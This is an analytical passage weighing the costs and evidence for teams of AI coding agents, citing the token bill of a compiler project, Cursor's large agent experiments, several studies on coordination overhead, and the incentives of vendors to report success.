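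The compiler project is unusual in having a complete bill for its agents. They read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. This cost just under $20,000, or about $10 for each of nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents read about 14 tokens for every one they wrote, so most of the volume was repeated reading of code, notes and test results. Carlini considers the total a fraction of the cost of writing the compiler by hand, but it leaves out Carlini's own time.

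Cursor doesn't report what its experiments cost, only that they used "trillions of tokens". At the compiler project's average of about $9 per million tokens, one trillion would cost over $9 million. Cursor used other models and may have paid much less, so this figure is only a guide to the scale.

Independent figures are scarce. Bai, Huang and colleagues (April 2026) describe *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* as the first systematic study of how agents use tokens in programming tasks, but it doesn't compare teams with single agents. In *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination*, Dubey (2026) reports that teams of five agents reviewing code in production use 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per review, of which 29% to 38% is context the agents don't act on, but gives no source for these figures. One of the paper's proofs also gives 1 minus 0.797 as at most 0.003, when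 the answer is 0.203, so its numbers may be unreliable.

The number of deployed systems that use several agents is even less certain. Anthropic calls the pairing of one agent that writes with another that checks "among the most deployed" designs but gives no count. The company does report what people use its own Research feature for. Software development is the largest category, at 10% of use, followed by professional and technical writing and business strategy at 8% each. This use shows that people find the feature useful, but they might have been just as satisfied with a single agent that searched for longer.

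### Real projects against controlled tests

The large projects seem to contradict Kim and colleagues, who concluded that teams run out of reasoning capacity beyond three or four agents. Their curve, extended to 100 agents, gives about 7,700 turns per task. Cursor ran several hundred agents and reports that useful throughput grew in proportion to the number of workers.

Much of the difference probably comes from which agents communicate with each other. If 100 agents each read one message from every other agent, they read 9,900 messages in total. If 100 workers each send one note to their planner, only 100 messages need to be read. Cursor's workers don't debate, negotiate or know about one another, so its system avoids most of the coordination that made teams inefficient in the experiments. Anthropic similarly observes that agents work together well when they treat each other as tools with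 defined inputs and outputs, and badly when they have to deal with each other as lasting colleagues.

The projects also allowed agents to recover from mistakes. The programming pairs studied by Khatua and colleagues had only one merge, which passed or failed. The compiler agents could pull in the merged code, see what had broken and keep trying for two weeks. Agents that fail half of their merges can still finish a project if the tests expose the failures and there is money for repairs. They will do much worse when only the first attempt counts, or when nobody has written the tests.

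The 45% rule is hard to apply to work on this scale. No single agent would have written the compiler in one session, so by that measure a team should help. But an agent could probably fix a typical failing test without a team, and the sixteen compiler agents mostly worked this way, each alone on a different job.

The companies behind these reports also have reasons to report success. Anthropic sells the models, and teams use more tokens than single agents. Cursor and Cognition sell products that run agents. Fortune (2026) reports that both Cursor and OpenAI, whose models Cursor used, presented the browser as a sign that AI will soon take on entire projects. Companies have little reason to report on a large team that spent millions of dollars and produced nothing, so these reports can't show how often such teams succeed.

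The advice that goes against those interests is more credible. Anthropic loses sales if customers take its advice and replace a team with a single agent. Cursor's list of failed designs makes its product look harder to build, and other developers can use the list whatever they think of the browser.

The companies involved could afford a better comparison. Carlini's project cost less than $20,000, so Anthropic could repeat it with four agents instead of sixteen, keeping the model, tests and number of sessions the same but spreading the sessions over eight weeks instead of two. An equally good compiler would mean that the other twelve agents had only saved time, while a better one would mean that some of the original budget had gone on agents interfering with each other.
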